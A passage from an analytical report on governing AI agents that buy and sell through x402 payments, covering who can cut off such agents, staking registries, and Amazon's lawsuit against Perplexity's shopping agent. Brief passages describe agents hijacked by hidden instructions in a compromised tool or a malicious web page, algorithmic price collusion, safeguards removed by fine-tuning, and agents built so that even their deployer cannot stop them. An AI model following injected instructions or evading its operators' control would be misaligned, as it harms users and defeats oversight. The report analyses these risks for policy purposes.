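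The third registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator could repeat a job with its own deposit at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the main networks by May 2026, and Base's documentation lists only the other two registries. Under the earlier text of the standard, only the agent's owner or operator can request a check, and a seller of invented lithium prices would have no reason to request one. Even a proof that a particular model wrote the report would not show that the prices in it are right.

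Agents can use x402 without registering under ERC-8004. An agent with poor ratings can register again under a new number or keep selling without registering.

### Who can still cut off an agent

The trading firm has the most direct control over its own agent. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains that each authorisation covers a single transfer, so there is no standing permission for the firm to cancel. The firm can stop the agent from signing or move the money out of the agent's wallet. An authorisation the agent has already signed could still go through, but it soon expires, after about a minute in PayAI's example.

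The firm can also set limits in advance. Coinbase provides software that caps each payment and the total over a period, and can restrict the agent to an approved list of sellers. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the software counts the money as spent. These controls exist only for TypeScript, so developers who work in Python have to build their own.

Other companies and sellers have to protect themselves against agents they don't run. The table lists what each of them can stop and what the agent's operator could do next.

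| Who can act | What they can stop | What the operator could do next |
|---|---|---|
| A seller's server | Purchases from that seller by a particular wallet | Pay from a new wallet, or buy elsewhere |
| The catalogue | A seller's appearance in its search results | Use another directory, or send buyers a link |
| The facilitator | Payments that it would otherwise submit | Switch to another facilitator, or submit payments directly |
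| The stablecoin issuer | All transfers of its token to or from an address | Start again with a new wallet or another token, without the frozen money |
| The model provider | Use of its models through a particular account | Switch provider, or run a downloaded model |
| The host | Software running on its computers | Move to another host, or to the operator's own machine |

The main catalogue for x402 services is Coinbase's Bazaar. It adds a service automatically, without an application, within 10 to 15 minutes of the service's first successful payment through Coinbase's facilitator. Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement" and does not claim that the services' output is correct. It also tells sellers that there is no delisting mechanism. Services that lose traffic rank lower in search results, and those that stop responding become inactive, but neither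 rule would remove a fraudulent service that keeps selling. Coinbase could presumably take down an entry because it runs the catalogue, but its guidance gives buyers no procedure for requesting this.

Coinbase is stricter as a facilitator. It checks both wallets in every payment against US sanctions lists and for signs of financial crime, first when it verifies the payment and again when it settles it. If it declines the payment, no money or goods change hands. Base notes that sellers also need a key from Coinbase to use this facilitator, which gives Coinbase another way to refuse them.

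A rejected seller can go to one of the other facilitators or run its own. Rejection may still be a setback, since Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator dominated on each of the two blockchains they studied. A seller who leaves Coinbase's facilitator also loses the payments that keep its Bazaar listing up to date. But the screening covers only who is paying and being paid, so a seller of worthless reports with a new wallet would pass as long as nothing connects the wallet to sanctions or known crime.

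Circle can block a wallet's USDC whichever facilitator submits the payment. According to Circle's design document, only the holder of the "blacklister" role in the program that tracks USDC balances can block an address, and each block appears on the public ledger. Under Circle's access-denial policy, a blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC, so its entire USDC balance is stuck. Circle cannot freeze individual tokens, so it could not hold the $4 from a fraudulent sale without also freezing the rest of the seller's USDC.

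The policy allows a block on two grounds. One is a threat to the security of USDC itself, such as the theft of the keys Circle uses to create tokens. The other is a legal requirement, such as a court order, in which case Circle may lift the block once the authority confirms the order no longer applies. Circle's *USDC Terms* are much broader and allow it to block addresses that it decides "in its sole discretion" may be connected with illegal activity or a breach of the terms. A wallet's owner therefore cannot count on a court reviewing the case first.

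Circle has used this power sparingly. Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* (2026) reports that it had blocked about 372 addresses since USDC launched, freezing roughly $110 million. By comparison, Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 wallets that paid through x402 on Base alone in 280 days. Critics have accused Circle of freezing both too readily and too slowly. It blocked 16 business wallets in a sealed civil case and later released one of them. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) reports that days after those blocks, $230 million in stolen USDC moved without being stopped. A freeze works only if it comes before the money leaves the wallet, and an x402 payment settles in about a second.

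Circle also has some control over cashing out. Anyone can hold USDC without being Circle's customer, but they have to open an account and pass identity checks to exchange it for dollars with Circle. A seller could avoid Circle's checks by selling the tokens to someone else, or by letting its agent spend them on other services.

The model provider and the host can interrupt an agent's work, but closing an account with either does not in itself affect the agent's wallet or its ERC-8004 identity. The operator can connect both to a different model on a different computer. Some hosts combine several kinds of control. AWS lets developers run agents that pay through x402 without holding the secret keys themselves. The developer can set a spending limit, such as $1 that expires after five minutes, and Coinbase screens and logs every payment, according to *AI Agents Can Now Pay In USDC On AWS* (2026).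 An agent there uses an open protocol under conditions much like those of a company platform. If its operator moved it to a private computer with its own wallet, most of those conditions would no longer apply.

Some agents are set up so that even the person who deployed them cannot stop them. In the speculative design work *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) argue that this spreads responsibility thinly among many suppliers and investors and leaves outsiders with measures such as delisting the agent or freezing its money.

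### The $4 report on an open network

Suppose the trading firm's agent finds the seller in the Bazaar. Neither wallet has any link to sanctions or known crime, so Coinbase's facilitator approves the payment. The price of 4 USDC is well within the firm's $50 budget. The agent pays and receives the false report moments later. As on the card network, the transaction passes every check, but none of the checks covers whether the lithium prices are accurate.

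When the firm discovers that the figures are invented, it has the seller's web address and wallet address. It can look up every payment the wallet has received, which it could not do if the seller took cards. Ten thousand payments of $4 would suggest $40,000 in sales. They would not prove fraud, and a seller that used many wallets would look smaller than it was. But the firm could publish the wallet address and ask other buyers to compare their reports with real prices.

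The firm has fewer ways to act on what it finds. It can leave the seller off its agent's approved list and ask for a refund, but the seller can ignore the request. If the seller has an ERC-8004 identity, the firm can post a low score, with the false report and the payment reference as evidence. Other buyers would benefit only if their agents read the scores and could tell this score from a fake one.

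The companies around the payment have little reason to intervene. Coinbase screens for sanctions and financial crime, and one complaint about bad data may not count as either. Under its access-denial policy, Circle would wait for a legal order, which nobody is likely to seek over $4. The firm probably doesn't know which model wrote the report, so it has no model provider to contact. Its best option may be the host of the seller's website, because the firm can identify the host and show it the false report.

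If the firm had lost thousands of dollars by trading on the prices, legal action might be worthwhile, but the firm would need the seller's name. The host might have it, and so might an exchange where the seller converts USDC into dollars. Either might refuse to hand it over without a court order.

Even if the host takes the website down, the seller can put the same report on a new server, create a new wallet and get back into the Bazaar by buying one copy from itself, which would only move $4 between its own wallets. Within about a quarter of an hour of that payment, the report could be on sale again with no ratings or complaints. On a card network, a seller who lost its merchant account would have to pass another acquirer's checks.

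## The theoretical case for corporate control and for open access

People who favour corporate control want to make it hard for sellers who cheat to return. People who favour open access worry that a company could also use its power to refuse entry for other purposes, such as shutting out a competitor's agent. Both sides rely on factual assumptions, for example about how well gatekeepers screen sellers and how easily users can leave.

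### Filtering out bad sellers

Filtering helps most with goods that buyers can't judge in advance, such as data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare data with used cars, whose faults the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. A car buyer can return the car after a test drive, but a data buyer who sees a sample keeps whatever was useful in it, so sellers are reluctant to show much. A central marketplace could inspect whole datasets and refuse to list the worst. For the lithium report, it would only have to compare a few figures with published prices.

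Whether a marketplace would check a product depends partly on how much commission it earns from it. A 10% commission on a $4 report is 40 cents, which doesn't pay for much checking. If 10,000 buyers want the same report, the commission comes to $4,000, which easily covers a check. But Rothschild and colleagues expect agents to assemble customised products for each buyer. If every buyer gets a different report, the marketplace can no longer check one file for thousands of buyers.

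The argument also needs evidence that gatekeepers inspect what agents sell and that bad sellers fail the inspection. The examples so far are not encouraging. Visa's payment checks don't cover the quality of what the buyer receives, and Amazon's app offered products the shops had never sold.

Open networks have a partial substitute. Allen and colleagues describe "oracles", services that fetch outside information for a program and can provide evidence of which website it came from. A seller could attach this evidence to show that its lithium prices came from a well-known exchange, and a cautious buyer's agent could refuse any report without it. But if the exchange's website is wrong, the report will be wrong too. An oracle would also help little with forecasts, because no website can show today whether a prediction of next year's price is right.

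### Insuring users against mistakes

Rothschild and colleagues thought a walled garden could insure users against their agents' mistakes. This insurance would also give the platform a reason to prevent those mistakes. Suppose a platform expects to refund $100,000 of bad purchases a year and could prevent half of them by spending $30,000 on better checks. The checks would save it $20,000 overall. If users bore the losses instead, the platform would have much less reason to spend the $30,000.

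This works only if companies agree to bear the losses. American Express does so for some agent errors, but Target does not. Controlling entry makes it easier for a company to offer insurance but doesn't require it to.

An independent insurer could cover agents on an open network, but it would have trouble detecting false claims. One person could run both the buying agent and the selling agent, sell themselves a worthless report and ask for compensation. A platform that has verified its account holders has a better chance of noticing that the same person runs both agents.

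### Patterns across many trades

A platform can compare refunds and complaints from thousands of buyers, which no single buyer can do. It can also look for harms that none of the traders would notice or report.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives the example of price collusion. Several shops tell their agents to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle above the competitive level even though the agents never exchange messages. As evidence that software can do this, the report cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were not based on language models.

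The shops profit from these prices, so they have no reason to complain. A marketplace that records every price change could spot the matching rises and suspend the agents. But a marketplace that charges a percentage commission also earns more when prices go up, as long as buyers don't leave. The argument therefore depends on the operator acting against patterns that make it money.

It also assumes that spotting patterns requires a single operator, and there is some evidence against this. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. A public ledger lets anyone look for patterns in payments, though it doesn't record prices that buyers turned down.

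### Giving a government someone to deal with

A government can license a company, audit its records and order it to remove an agent. Allen and colleagues point out that on a decentralised network, no operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse its payments. A bad reputation forms only after the first victims have been harmed, and it may never attach to someone who runs an agent anonymously.

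Governments still have some control over open networks, since a court can order Circle to freeze a wallet. The compliance argument depends on how many harmful agents need a service that only a company subject to such orders can provide, and on how easily their operators can replace that service. These companies' legal duties vary by country, and courts are still working out how they apply to agents.

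Model providers are a good test of this argument because people can run a model themselves instead. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, which is the use of a model after training, and found that major providers already used the underlying technology for fifteen of them commercially. For example, companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities and record what those customers run.

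These ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user with low to medium technical ability. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state-level operator. A user who downloads a model can also remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). Ansari treats models running on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage, because controls that work through a platform are less effective there.

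This weakens the case for relying on model providers and cloud companies to police agents much more than it weakens the case for controlling a marketplace. As Ansari notes, controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. An agent that runs on a laptop still can't shop at Amazon if Amazon blocks it, and it still needs Visa's approval to join Visa's scheme. Its operator can escape those controls only by trading elsewhere, so the marketplace's power depends on how many worthwhile buyers and sellers the operator can find there.

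Closer control of inference would have drawbacks too. Checking each request to a model intrudes on users' privacy more than checking the occasional training run. Providers would also have to apply identity rules to huge numbers of small, automated requests, although those rules were designed for a few large customers.

### Market power

Platforms such as Amazon charge sellers referral fees and decide how to rank them. Rothschild and colleagues thought agents could weaken this power by dealing with sellers directly and making it easy to switch between intermediaries. But a large company could give away an agent and restrict who it can deal with. In March 2025 Meta launched free agents for businesses' Facebook and Instagram pages, and only people on Meta's platforms could use them. Users might end up with one agent for work and another for home that cannot coordinate.

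Central control doesn't always leave buyers and sellers worse off. Allen and colleagues describe a study by Filippas and colleagues of a vehicle-rental marketplace that took over pricing from the owners. Renters paid less and owners' total revenue rose, although owners earned substantially less per rented hour. The marketplace could set better prices because it had more information than any one owner. Allen and colleagues add that central pricing harms sellers when the operator cares only about overall revenue, and that outsiders usually cannot see how it sets prices.

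The market-power argument therefore depends on how hard it is for users and sellers to leave. If leaving is easy, a platform that abuses its position will lose business even without new rules on access. Agents may make leaving easier by comparing offers across many sites and moving a user's details between them, but only if the sites let them in. A platform can therefore block agents to keep switching difficult and preserve its market power.

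Open protocols don't guarantee competition either, as the dominance of x402's leading facilitators shows. Rothschild and colleagues expect that if one discovery service becomes dominant on an open web of agents, paid placement will influence rankings.

### Conflicts of interest and reliance on one company

Platforms can have both security and commercial reasons for blocking an agent, and the conflict-of-interest argument depends on the assumption that they block more agents than security requires. An outside auditor could test this assumption by checking whether a platform holds its own agent to the same standards as the agents it blocks.

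A company's mistakes also affect everyone who depends on it. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) warns that central oversight creates single points of failure and can fall under the influence of the businesses it is meant to oversee. A seller that Amazon removes by mistake loses all of its Amazon customers at once, whereas on an open network it might lose its place in one directory and keep its other customers.

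This argument assumes that the parts of an open network fail independently, but many agents may depend on the same model or software tool. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who compromises a popular tool on a community-run server. The tool still returns the data agents request, but adds hidden instructions to forward private information. Within hours, agents at dozens of organisations are following those instructions, even though the organisations have no dealings with one another. Because nobody is in charge of the whole network, nobody can withdraw the tool from all of them at once.

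### The right to delegate

The arguments so far compare the consequences of two ways of running a market. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) start instead from what a user is entitled to do. They are researchers in philosophy, law and computer science, with one co-author at the AI company Imbue. They propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

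Under the delegation principle, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking that agent. The agent does not need a right of its own because it exercises the user's right. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, since obstructing the relative also obstructs the patient. They also compare it to a web browser, which a site should not choose for its visitors.

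One objection is that services often forbid customers to share their accounts with other people. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. This is true of the agent, but the company that makes it might have paid for access, since it may want the platform's prices and product data for its own business. The delegation principle forbids such collection, because an agent that gathers training data for its maker has gone beyond the user's instructions. A platform would have trouble enforcing that limit, since it can see which pages the agent opens but not what the maker does with them later.

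Under the transparency principle, platforms should say which agents they admit, which they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could use a site anonymously, the agent would normally only have to show that somebody had authorised it. These requirements are stricter than those of x402, which doesn't require names. Pattison and colleagues' argument therefore defends users' access to platforms but gives little support to anonymous agents.

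The last principle, proportional restriction, allows a platform to limit agents in response to concrete risks. The evidence can come from past incidents, or from tests that reveal a credible way for agents to cause harm. A restriction has to pass three tests:

1. It must be suited to its stated aim.
2. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

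Suppose a data marketplace bans all outside agents after one of them sells a false lithium report. The ban would pass the first test because it would stop outside agents from selling false reports there. It would probably fail the second because the marketplace could instead remove that seller or require new sellers to leave a deposit.

Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as reasons for restrictions. They would also let a support group or another community meant for humans exclude agents, if it could justify doing so. They reject restrictions that protect a platform from competition, keep users' data locked in, or are based on speculation about what might go wrong.

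A platform that applies the three tests itself still has a conflict of interest, while a regulator would need access to the platform's evidence to apply them. Pattison and colleagues suggest starting with disclosure laws, under which users would at least know when a platform is blocking their agents.

### Objections to a right of access

Pattison and colleagues consider eight objections, and some of their answers are much stronger than others. On server costs, platforms told them that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Their proposal lets platforms restrict access when costs justify it, which is a good answer because a platform can measure the load and then cap it or charge for it. The proposal also would not protect programs that collect training data, which generate most AI traffic. In Cloudflare's figures for 2025, those programs generated up to 32 times as much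 traffic as agents acting for users.

Lost advertising is harder to deal with, because an agent can read a page without any person seeing the adverts. Pattison and colleagues note that people may already use ad blockers, and they expect publishers to earn more from licences and small payments by agents. They also find large platforms' complaints unconvincing, since publishers have accused those platforms of taking their advertising income. These arguments do not help a small publisher whose income falls before the new payments arrive. They say platforms could impose restrictions based on cost in this case, but they argue elsewhere that protecting an advertising model does not justify banning agents, so it is unclear which rule would apply to the small publisher.

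Another worry is that companies collecting training data will disguise their programs as users' agents. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms block any agent that fails to identify itself and its principal. This would stop anonymous scrapers, but not an identified shopping agent whose maker quietly keeps a copy of everything it reads. Someone would have to audit the maker to detect the copying.

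Platforms also argue that they own their servers and shouldn't have to share them. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that US law generally imposes no duty to help a competitor, but they want to change it. They note that the law has long protected ad blockers and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. The comparison works well for an agent that reads a page to its user, but less well for one that places orders, since a screen reader never commits a shop to anything. They also argue that platforms that present themselves as neutral meeting places should not dictate how people use them. That argument applies to a marketplace of independent sellers, but hardly to a shop that sells only its own stock.

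Agents could also overwhelm communities that people run for each other. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing and creating Wikipedia pages. Volunteers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, and they seem to be right. Because they accept evidence of likely harm, Wikipedia could act before hundreds of such agents arrived.

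Their least convincing answer is to the objection that autonomous agents are dangerous. They say they support access only for authenticated agents that stay within their users' instructions. But a malicious web page can trick an authenticated agent into sending money to the wrong person, and the shops' agents in the price-collusion example are also following their principals' instructions. Authentication would help an investigator find the people responsible afterwards, but it would not prevent either harm. Security tests are needed to measure how often attacks like the malicious web page succeed.

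Pattison and colleagues are more cautious about inequality. Some early evidence suggests that people with weaker agents get worse deals from those with stronger ones. The researchers mention two possible remedies, a basic agent for everyone and a system for matching agents of similar ability, and admit that neither will be easy. They also doubt that this inequality would be worse than the power platforms already have over their users. Closing a market would not necessarily help, because a platform could sell better agents to those who pay more. But a platform could also give everyone the same agent, which would be hard to arrange on an open network.

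The two remaining objections challenge the proposal less. One is that AI agents often fail to credit the websites they draw on. Pattison and colleagues reply that chatbots already do this and that AI companies should fix it whether or not platforms admit agents. The other is that the proposal doesn't go far enough, since firms also keep records in business software whose suppliers have started to block agents. Pattison and colleagues agree that the same principles should apply to that software. The trading firm could then use an agent to search its own accounts without asking its software supplier for permission.

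### Rules shared by several organisations

A group of organisations can also agree on rules without giving one company control, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance. The members may write the rules together or accept rules set by an intermediary, so the term covers both an association of equals and a company marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare it to international aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems working under shared rules.

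They leave each organisation to control its own agents, for example by limiting their spending or requiring a person to approve large purchases. The shared framework covers what passes between organisations. It can define terms such as "delivery", name an arbitrator, tie each agent to a known principal and require members to sign records of what their agents did.

One of their examples shows why both parts are useful. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, an employee corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. Once the agent has agreed, however, the company cannot cancel on its own, because the supplier may already have set the goods aside. A cooling-off period in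 the shared rules would give the company time to withdraw.

An association of data sellers could use similar rules for the $4 lithium report. It could hold each payment for a day and require the seller to sign a record of the file it delivered. A buyer who found invented figures within that day could ask the arbitrator for a refund. The association would also be a gatekeeper, because it would have to decide whom to admit, but its members would share that decision.

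For this to work, members have to enforce the rules even when breaking them is profitable. Reid and colleagues recognise this problem with price collusion and propose that the shared agreement make monitoring compulsory. But if sellers run the association, they may all prefer high prices and have little interest in strict monitoring. Buyers or a regulator would need a say in the rules and access to the records.

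Reid and colleagues see two ways to deploy agents where no common framework exists. An organisation can give its agent very limited powers, or it can let it do more and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. In both cases they advise treating every unfamiliar agent as a possible attacker. The voluntary approach still lacks much of what it needs. Let's Encrypt made secure websites common by issuing free certificates automatically, but no comparable organisation issues widely trusted identities to agents. Reid and colleagues also found no working reputation system that both stops people from escaping a bad record under a new name and encourages them to report bad experiences.

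Supporters of voluntary standards have to assume that enough operators will adopt them. Honest sellers have a reason to join if buyers prefer verified agents, but dishonest sellers will stay out as long as they can find buyers who don't check for verification.

### Competing services on a shared network

Allen and colleagues discuss another way to have a useful common market without one company controlling it. They borrow the phrase "monopoly without a monopolist," which Huberman and colleagues used for public blockchains. People gather on one ledger because others are already there, but no single party decides who may use it, and many computer operators compete to process transactions. Allen and colleagues compare this to rules that require the owner of local telephone lines to lease them to competing internet providers on equal terms.

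In a data market of this kind, buyers and sellers would share one protocol and choose among competing providers of search, pricing, identity checks and dispute resolution. The trading firm might use a search service that drops sellers with many complaints. It could also agree on an arbitrator with the seller in advance and place the $4 in escrow, where a program holds the money until the release conditions are met. SingularityNET, an existing market for AI services, uses escrow that pays the provider on delivery. Payment on delivery would not protect the buyer of the lithium report, because the seller did deliver a file. The program would have to hold the money until the buyer checked the figures or the arbitrator decided.

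Competition helps only if users can tell a good service from a bad one. A dishonest seller would prefer a lenient arbitrator, and the firm's agent might accept one without knowing its record. The services also have to earn money, and a search service that charges sellers for prominent positions would have the same conflict of interest as a platform. Unhappy users could, however, switch to another search service without leaving the market.

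Allen and colleagues leave open which services a market should separate and whether users would want to bring their own arbitrator. The decentralised data and model markets they surveyed do little to settle either question. Most use blockchains for payment, but their designers or sellers set the prices, as in ordinary online markets. Allen and colleagues found it unclear what else decentralisation had changed for buyers and sellers.

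A company might adopt such an arrangement voluntarily. Allen and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises to limit its advertising. Users may not believe the promise, because the company could break it once they depend on the platform. If the company irreversibly hands the decision to its users, the promise becomes believable and more people may join. The same reasoning could apply to a promise not to block rival agents.

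### Registries with money at stake

Some proposals replace the gatekeeper with participants who put up a deposit, called a stake, and lose some or all of it if they break the rules. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues propose ETHOS, a global registry that would place each agent in one of four risk categories. Oracles would supply information about the agent's behaviour. Validators would stake tokens, vote on whether the information was accurate, and lose tokens if they approved false information. Software could then automatically withdraw an agent's certificates or freeze its deployment, while independent reviewers would examine the evidence in disputes. ETHOS would also require insurance.

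*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) extends staking to the agents themselves, in a framework Chaffer calls "purely theoretical". A trading agent would stake a certificate to gain access to live market data, lose part of the stake if it manipulated prices and face a temporary ban for repeat offences. Human reviewers could overrule automatic penalties. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a blockchain system in which separate parts write the rules, carry out tasks and judge the results. Ruan illustrates it with a design for international payments. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose own token would provide the stakes, so the foundation has an interest in the idea.

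A simple calculation shows what staking requires. Suppose validators can keep a bribe, *B*, and lose their combined stake, *S*, if someone discovers that they approved a false report. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the expected penalty exceeds the bribe only when:

*p* × *S* > *B*

A seller who expects to make $40,000 from false lithium reports could offer validators a bribe of up to that amount. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the validators would have to stake more than $400,000 to make the bribe unattractive. With an even chance, $80,000 would be enough. Staking therefore works best where fraud is easy to discover, but the lithium seller profits because few buyers check the figures.

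The system also needs a way to decide whether a report was false. If the validators decide by majority vote, a seller who bribes the majority can make the honest minority look wrong and lose their stakes. Oracles can help when a reliable source exists, but a buyer could then consult that source directly, without validators.

Another problem is that if each token carries one vote, the richest participants have the most power. Chaffer proposes limiting how many tokens each participant can stake for voting. Allen and colleagues describe quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet would have 100 votes, but if they split the tokens equally among 100 wallets, they would have 10 votes per wallet, or 1,000 in total. Participants could also get around a per-participant limit by opening more wallets.

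Both remedies therefore need a reliable way to tell whether several wallets belong to one person. Someone would have to check identities and refuse people who fail the check, which brings back part of the gatekeeper's job. Many blockchain communities already make a similar compromise in their voting by appointing a small security council that can overturn a result if it suspects fraud.

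## What courts and regulators have decided about exclusion and liability

Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its shop by suing Perplexity and blocking Meta's agent, Muse. The lawsuit led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally enter a platform, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court ruled against Amazon but did not order it to let agents in.

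### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. At a user's request, the Assistant can log into their Amazon account, compare products and place an order. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Software usually identifies itself with a "user-agent string", a label sent with each request for a web page. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

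On 31 October 2025 Amazon sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), telling it to stop "covertly" entering the Amazon store. Four days later it sued in a federal court in San Francisco. Amazon said the Assistant broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It also complained that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that login details stayed on users' own machines, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). It accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising, which agents don't look at.

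An earlier case favoured Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a company's access to a platform was unauthorised if it continued after the platform sent a cease-and-desist letter, even if users had willingly given the company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) points out that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

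On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, barring the Assistant from password-protected Amazon accounts. She refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon put up a $1 billion bond in case the order proved wrong, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

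### Why the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and obtained information as a result. It would also have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal turned on the word "accessed", and therefore on how Comet works:

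1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
5. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the user's computer but never directly with Amazon's. The judges drew on a description of this system in a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, wrote with four other organisations. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), both companies had described the system in much the same way.

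Amazon argued that the route didn't matter because Perplexity was in control. In its brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon compared Perplexity to someone who sends a mail bomb and blames the postman. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the user's address at checkout.

The judges relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) rather than choosing between these comparisons. In that case, the Supreme Court read "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. Under that reading, receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's system. The Assistant could not count as the one who entered either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and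 concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whether the user or Perplexity used it to access Amazon. The judges treated it as the user's tool because the user gave it the task and the user's browser contacted Amazon. Amazon's argument has some force, though, because Perplexity's servers chose many of the steps in between.

Another reason the judges read the CFAA narrowly is that it is also a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity violated the CFAA, its users might be guilty of helping it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's concern that Amazon's reading could expose users to criminal liability.

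The court also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that in *Power Ventures*, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray notes that the judges in that case had also focused on authorisation and had largely assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers.

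Amazon's claim under Californian law failed because the court again treated the user as the relevant person. That law defines access more broadly and covers anyone who "causes" unauthorised access. This is arguably the weaker part of the decision, because Perplexity's instructions do help cause the browser's requests.

Finally, the court weighed the harm on each side. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges considered this weak and abstract evidence of harm. Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

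### The limits of the ruling

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court also left open claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs.

The result could be different for the many agents that run on their maker's servers and contact websites from there, because they lack the step that protected Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. This gives developers a legal reason to route an agent's traffic through the user's own browser, which can also make it harder for a shop to tell the agent from a person. The ruling also removes one of the penalties for concealing an agent.

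The court also left open whether a developer might "access" a site if it had more control over its agent. This is harder to judge when the agent decides which site to use. A Comet user asks for a particular product, but the trading firm that wanted an outlook on lithium prices let its agent choose the seller. The developer built the agent, and no human picked the website. A court could still treat the firm as the user, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to consider such a case.

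Users may now bear some of the risk that Perplexity avoided. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but in the comments the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Suing customers would be bad for business, so Amazon seems more likely to warn them or restrict their accounts.

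### What has happened since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's servers contradicts what Perplexity told the judges. If Amazon could prove that those servers contact its site directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

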